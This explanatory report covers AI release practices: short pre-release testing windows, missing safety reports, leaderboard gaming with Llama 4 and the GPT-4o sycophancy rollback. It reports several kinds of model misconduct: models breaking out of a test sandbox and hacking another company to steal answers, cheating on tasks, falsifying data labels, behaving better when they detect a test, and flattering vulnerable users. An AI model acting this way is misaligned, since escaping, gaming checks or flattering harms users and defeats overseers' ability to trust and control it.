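METR had the final version for a week, but only two days passed between the warning and the first draft. For GPT-4.5, METR received only an earlier checkpoint, a week before the release. It wrote that its tests were not enough to rule out all large-scale risks, in a post preserved on Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*.

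A longer testing period doesn't solve this problem by itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a lot over 20 working days, so testers who start early may finish with results for a version that nobody will use. To give testers both a long period and the final version, a company has to stop changing the model and wait while they test it, which puts it at a disadvantage when rivals launch every few weeks.

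Slow connections use up some of the remaining time. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the company caps how much they can send through it. METR analysed 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at its main software tasks and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens for each. If every attempt used its full allowance, the total would be about 12 billion tokens, which would take eight and a half days over a connection that carried a million tokens a minute (an invented figure, for illustration). METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens. With that limit, the attempts would take about 32 hours, or four days if three teams shared the connection equally.

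Testers who are short of time also have to rely on existing tests. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because, according to the system card that miclchen quotes, the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop.

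In September 2026, Apollo reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after testing a near-final version for three days. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41–51% of samples, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

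More time would not fix every problem with testing. METR estimated the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Extra weeks with the same tasks would not have closed that gap, because METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no sabotage of safety research by a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but they warn that they could have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

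### Faster tests and earlier tests

OpenAI answered the Financial Times by pointing to its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models. The reply is partly convincing, because automated testing lets staff do more in a day than they could in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacks by purpose-built models that adapt to the target's responses, and a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. With such tools, GPT-4's testers might have needed much less than two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. The drop in testing days therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI has given up.

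People still have to check what the tools find. An AI monitor flagged 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and confirmed only 14. When Souly and colleagues reviewed a sample of the runs that their AI judge had flagged as sabotage, every run in the sample was a false alarm. The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The companies run the largest automated efforts, which do little to help an outside team with three days and a shared connection.

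Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on the period before a launch. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in an X post quoted by Axios. In a recent example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a locked-down internal test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal test answers, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A check just before public launch would have come too late to prevent the unreleased model's actions.

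A lack of testing time doesn't explain this incident well. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. OpenAI therefore already had a warning about this kind of behaviour. A more secure test environment would probably have helped more than another week of evaluation.

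OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. A model such as GPT-6 Astra must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally, and that use is restricted at first. METR also looked beyond a single launch in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, estimating how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months, because some of the risks it studies can arise before a release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining companies' internal incidents and whether their own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

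Testing during training would also reduce the effect of competition on safety checks. A team that had followed a model for months would have less left to do in the last week, so an early launch would disrupt its work less. The British institute has considered a version of this in which it does most of its work on earlier "proxy" models similar to the one the company plans to release. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how similar the two must be. Testers would still need to check the final version for anything added late in training.

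The larger obstacle is that companies decide which outside evaluators get access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side", and he attributes short testing periods and limited connections to that dependence. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report covered in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic has not explained the decision. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only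 days earlier, so this may have been a single exception. Testing during training would require companies to give evaluators longer access, starting before the models are finished.

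## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: releases without a safety report

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's testing from the report its maker publishes. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, three weeks before publishing such a report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for programmers, without one. Neither company said it had skipped required tests. Both releases led to disputes over when a company must test again and publish the results, a question that matters more as companies release small updates more often.

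### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5* that the model had debuted in first place on the LMArena leaderboard (now called Arena) "by a significant margin". The newsletter Transformer reported in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement did not contain the word "safety", and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. In Transformer's view, ChatGPT's new image generator still got more publicity that week.

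Critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made on three occasions, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) list in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.
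- After a G7 meeting in October 2023, Google committed to a code that calls for public reporting of advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it assesses risks and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, though it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute. On 16 April it published a six-page model card. A spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

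According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family and would publish the next one after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also publishes separate reports on dangerous capabilities at intervals. When the card came out, Google had not yet published the detailed report, though it had already changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" and announced wide access for American college students.

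Google's defence has some basis, because none of the passages Fortune quotes from the three pledges sets a deadline. But a company gains a leaderboard rank and its first users the day it releases a model to the public. If calling a model "experimental" delays the safety report but not those gains, companies have a reason to use the label freely.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the thin model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them but decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google's statement fits both explanations, since the company said it had tested the model but did not say the tests were complete.

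In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, of violating international safety pledges. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", TIME reported. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that they also asked the company to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to give a timeline for its safety reports. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, but anyone can check the dates on which its complaint about lateness is based. In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 parliamentarians, Baroness Kidron says that the public needs to know the timeline and who did the testing.

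Google was more cautious with Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for the same model. In a second post titled *Gemini 2.5*, published in May 2025, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Google had also called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model in March, so its descriptions don't explain why it delayed only Deep Think.

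### OpenAI's "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI published no system card. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April with a safety report.

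Whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier depends on the benchmark. The table shows percentage scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which compares the model with OpenAI's earlier releases.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 48.1 |
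| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 66.3 |

GPT-4.1 was far behind the reasoning models in mathematics, but it was the best of the five at fixing software. OpenAI promoted it for coding and running agents, so it was at or near the company's frontier in the field where OpenAI most wanted to sell it. A company that judges "frontier" by overall ability can miss that a specialised model is at the frontier in its own field. Coding skill is also relevant to cyberattacks, one of the dangers OpenAI tests for.

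OpenAI had a better argument available in its safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If so, a full round of tests would probably not have stopped the release of GPT-4.1. But nobody outside the company could check this. GPT-4o's evaluation had found some risks below OpenAI's danger threshold, and those risks could have risen above it in GPT-4.1, its stronger successor.

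A spokesperson defended the decision by citing that framework and a 2023 blog post, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The framework is dated 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether such models need testing, but that OpenAI should be clearer that it had dropped its commitment to test them.

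SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o by setting up a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and running more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. But the researchers had written the instructions for GPT-4o, and they got better results after spending four to five hours writing new ones on OpenAI's advice. So some of the difference came from instructions that didn't suit the new model. Businesses switching models would have faced the same problem, and a system card could have warned them.

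OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT because users wanted it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. This made the model available to a much wider public, though OpenAI had released it without a safety report, partly because of how it classified the model.

### How small updates add up

ChatGPT users already had some of GPT-4.1's improvements by then. At the launch, OpenAI said it had "gradually incorporated" many of the improvements in coding, instruction following and intelligence into GPT-4o, and that it would add more. Each of these updates kept the GPT-4o name and could look too small to need a new safety report.

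An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A company fully tests a model that scores 40 out of 100 on a quick automated test of dangerous laboratory skills. The company considers any score above 60 dangerous, and its rules require full tests whenever a new version scores at least 10 points higher than the previous one. It then releases five updates that each add 6 points, so the model reaches 70 without the rules requiring another full test.

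| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain since last full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 2 | 52 | 6 | 12 (full test) |
| Update 3 | 58 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 4 | 64 | 6 | 12 (full test) |
| Update 5 | 70 | 6 | 6 |

If the company compares each version only with the one before, it never runs another full test. By update 5 the model has gained 30 points, three times the amount that should trigger a full test, and it passed the danger line at update 4. If the company instead compares each version with the last one it fully tested, it tests updates 2 and 4 and finds the problem before releasing update 4.

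Even the better rule works only if the company runs the quick test every time and the test measures the right thing. Bankston worried that Google's policy of publishing one full report per model family could leave out versions the company had fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model behaves, even when its general scores barely move.

### When a new version needs new tests

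OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests for any new or updated release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. It lists four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company;
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it;
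- small updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability.

According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below its "High" threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. But staff can't find an unexpected gain without measuring it, so the exemption is safe only if they run at least a quick test on every update. OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments".

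METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve published frameworks and found that nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept a commitment.

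The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is stricter but also requires less for models similar to one already assessed. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, signatories must have outside evaluators test a model unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies also don't have to publish a summary of their safety report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". Exempting similar models is reasonable if the company always compares a new version with one that went through the full process. If it could compare the new version with the latest exempted one instead, the five updates in the example might all be exempted.

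OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and California's law, uses the safer comparison. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it updates a report sooner if, for example, further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. It sees no need for the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed "since the last update" of the report, so it counts several small gains together.

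The same policy has two weak points. OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may keep using the old one. OpenAI also says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, whereas the example requires a quick test on every update.

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, sets a deadline that the earlier pledges lacked. Developers must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The requirement is now in force for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review. The law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

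Under SB 53, Google's three-week delay would have been illegal if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing limit and its experimental release counted as deployment. The law would not have required a report for GPT-4.1 if OpenAI trained it with less computing than the limit, however well the model wrote code. For models above the limit, the word "substantially" matters most, because the developer is the first to judge whether an update changes a model enough to require a report.

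In 2026 the leading companies published reports for releases whose names suggested modest updates. Anthropic issued a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI used patterns in real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate how the newer model would behave in ordinary use. It expected about 47 in every 100,000 outputs to break its harassment policy before any other safeguards took effect. It also tested for deceptive behaviour. SB 53 may have encouraged these reports, but the timing alone can't establish that, and OpenAI had already published cards for some earlier variants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of model and system cards across the wider field as still uneven.

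### The cost of testing every update

Testing every update fully would use a lot of scarce expertise. Keenable counted 84 models in 2025, excluding updates released under an existing name. At 20 working days per model, the figure in the EU code, a single team would need about seven years to test them all. Many of the 84 were smaller or cheaper versions of a model that someone had already tested, and spending a month on each would leave evaluators even less time for the new models.

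OpenAI similarly argues for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, along with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check the automated results. In the example above, the company would run five quick tests and two full ones, which is much cheaper than five full ones.

This is a good argument against fully testing every release, but it is a weak defense of Google. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so publishing the results on launch day would have taken staff time but little or no extra testing. The argument also applies poorly to GPT-4.1, because that model scored 21 percentage points higher than GPT-4o at fixing software. OpenAI could have run its automated tests on the model and published a short report without taking up weeks of outside experts' time.

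Quick tests catch only the changes their designers thought to measure. A test of laboratory skills, for example, would not have shown that GPT-4.1 handled old security instructions worse than GPT-4o did. SplxAI found this by testing the model in a product like those its customers build.

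## Llama 4 and the version made for a leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised its second place on LMArena, the leaderboard where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had just debuted in first. Meta had earned that place with a special chat version, while the version people could download came 32nd. The dispute that followed concerned misleading advertising, not a dangerous model. Researchers had already begun counting the versions that companies tested privately on the leaderboard, and later that month they reported 27 from Meta.

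### How votes become a rating

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

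Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best predicts all the votes. If two models have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then, leaving ties aside:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

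Customers and investors rely on these scores, and TechCrunch reports in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* that the site influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles". Companies were competing for first place well before Llama 4. An experimental Gemini model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an updated GPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained first place for Google the next day. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google probably could not have topped the list twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

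### Two versions of Maverick

Meta entered a chat version of Maverick on the leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and described it in fine print as "optimized for conversationality". *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the high rank confused users because they didn't find Maverick better than lower-ranked models.

Some of the chat version's high ranking came from the length and formatting of its answers. When LMArena's scores were adjusted for these, the model fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on 11 April, and reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro,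 most of which had been out for months.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters, and promised to update its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. That is a reasonable defence of entering the model but a weak defence of advertising its rank, since a developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different version.

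Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's published results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by entering different models in different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticised much else about Meta's AI work. His account of LMArena matches Meta's own fine print, but his broader claim about other benchmarks rests on his word.

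### Twenty-seven private versions

LMArena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. Singh and colleagues studied which companies did this and how often. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Researchers combined records of about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had apparently removed the private tests from the data it released, so they also used a program to collect 5,864 matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and ask the anonymous models, "Who are you?"

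"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Another 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The count is approximate because a few attributions rest on only one or two answers to the question of who made the model, and a model that another company had built from Llama might also name Meta. The period counted also ended just before Llama 4's launch, when Meta had most reason to test. But LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, and it did not include the figure of 27 in its published list of the paper's errors.

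### The best of many

Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the highest score would have been too high, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues calculate that the typical error (one standard deviation) is 347.4 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

A single version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.97725<sup>27</sup>, or 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations (about 13 points) above that version's true level. The table gives the average error in the best score when all the versions are equally good.

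| Versions tested | Standard deviations | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Thirteen extra points would make a model look as if it won 52% of votes against an equal model. That is a trivial difference in quality, but it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to third in the Arena table for 16–22 November 2026, published in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary.

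Luck of this size can't explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd, since second and 30th place were 38 points apart even in that tightly packed 2026 table. The two versions behaved differently because Meta had optimised one for conversation.

Singh and colleagues therefore also simulated versions that differed in quality, and found that picking the best of 20 raised the score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in their paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match this result. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7*, written about an earlier form of the simulation, objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It also said they had confused luck with real differences between models, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion'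 Writeup* put the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

Both sides have a point. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. Luck in 3,000 votes raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to 21, so the best version scores about 42 points above the average one. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 reflect a real difference in how much voters like the answers. LMArena is right that luck plays the smaller part, but a company that picks this way still chooses the version that best suits the site's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of the company's customers.

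The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. The gap was indeed noise, which is why a company shouldn't be able to publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

### New rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. In its first reply on X, it wrote that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". This disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score. LMArena also said it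 had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of the experimental Maverick.

Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publication of every score. LMArena adopted neither proposal, but it did tighten its rules:

- In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish the votes behind the leaderboard.
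- By April 2026, a similar label, "preliminary", covered any model that a company had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A company that wanted a public score before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena would remove the model if the two differed.
- The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still allows companies to test several private versions.

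The written confirmation directly addresses what Meta did. Fresh votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If the site pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an error of 13 points would shrink to about 8. The launch-day headlines would already have appeared by then, so the label helps most if journalists repeat it, as IT之家 did in September 2026 when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash entered the table in eighth place. A company can still tune a model to the voters' taste, provided it releases that same model.

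### Rankings as a business in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena also sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. Sales reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena therefore depends partly on money from companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that a payment has ever changed a rank.

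Companies now have more rankings to compete for. In the November 2026 table, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon, Argon and Neon) held the top three places for text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, with the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which was nine months older. But Fable 5.2 ranked first for building web pages and, by a large margin, for work as an agent. A company can advertise whichever list makes it look best, which gives it a reason to tune models for particular fields. The separate lists also help buyers, since a programmer looking only at the text ranking would have missed Fable's strengths.

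### What voters can't judge

Tuning for the leaderboard doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts taken from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the copy without Arena data scored 66.5% and the one with 70% scored 65.9%. The experiment shows a large gain on one kind of prompt with no gain in general knowledge. LMArena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the comparisons, so the results can't show how much a live Arena score would rise.

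Voters are even less able to judge safety. Someone comparing two answers can't see whether a model would help a skilled attacker or what it would do over months of conversation. Maverick's rank was therefore almost useless for judging its safety, and the dispute over the rank is not evidence that Meta shortened its safety tests. Meta already knew the two versions differed, so more testing time wouldn't have prevented the dispute. It needed to disclose the difference next to the rank or advertise the rank of the model it was releasing.

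The same tendency towards pleasing answers can do more harm in a chatbot that people use every day, as OpenAI found later that month with an update to GPT-4o. If a company waits for votes before picking a final model, its safety testers are also more likely to spend time on a version it then discards.

In October 2026, Arena added a ranking that measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary results, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). The ranking gives companies a commercial reason to improve behaviour that voters in the older rankings could easily miss. If companies can privately test many versions of a model against it, it will need the same protection against them picking the version that scores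 best.

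## The GPT-4o update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that users had preferred to the existing version in a trial. Three days after finishing the rollout, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and encouraged almost anything they proposed, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. Experienced staff had noticed something wrong before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial had gone well.

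### From many candidates to HH

The fullest account of the decision is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many new versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently to improve science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. Staff picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

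In early 2023, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, started tracking how often people used it. He recalls that this was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. OpenAI argues that people come back to a product they find useful. That is often true, but the return rate doesn't distinguish between people who come back for help with a spreadsheet and people who come back for flattery.

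HH also went through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told The New York Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account in its post-mortem, writing that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It said some testers were more worried about a change in tone, though some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI knew that its testers had doubts, and it later described launching as "the wrong call".

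The update lasted less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- On Sunday 27 April, after two days of complaints, the company decided to withdraw it. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
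- On Monday 28 April OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Some of the answers were funny, such as when ChatGPT told a user that their idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but others were alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

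The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had just described as too sycophantic. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### How the training came to reward flattery

For HH, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

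The company tests many small adjustments separately, so a problem may not appear until they are combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points higher than a flattering one. A new reward for thumbs-up votes cuts that lead by 6 points, a change to the chatbot's memory cuts it by 3, and fresher data cuts it by 2. Each change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, by 4, 7 or 8 points. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 1 point, and training then makes flattery more common.

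Those numbers are made up. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally does. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, also blamed the system prompt that came with the update, according to Georgetown Law.

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o to please users long before this, which may explain why GG flattered people too. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Before GPT-4o's first release, versions trained heavily on these choices had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better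 than expected with LMArena's voters. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

### Would more time have helped?

A longer A/B test of the same kind probably would not have stopped the launch. The test measured thumbs-up votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained HH on thumbs-up votes. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval. Adding users would have made OpenAI more confident that users preferred HH without showing why.

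OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A trial lasting several months might have shown people tiring of the praise or becoming dependent on it, but the public noticed the flattery within two days. OpenAI could have found it just as quickly by having people read a sample of HH's conversations, and could then have delayed the launch.

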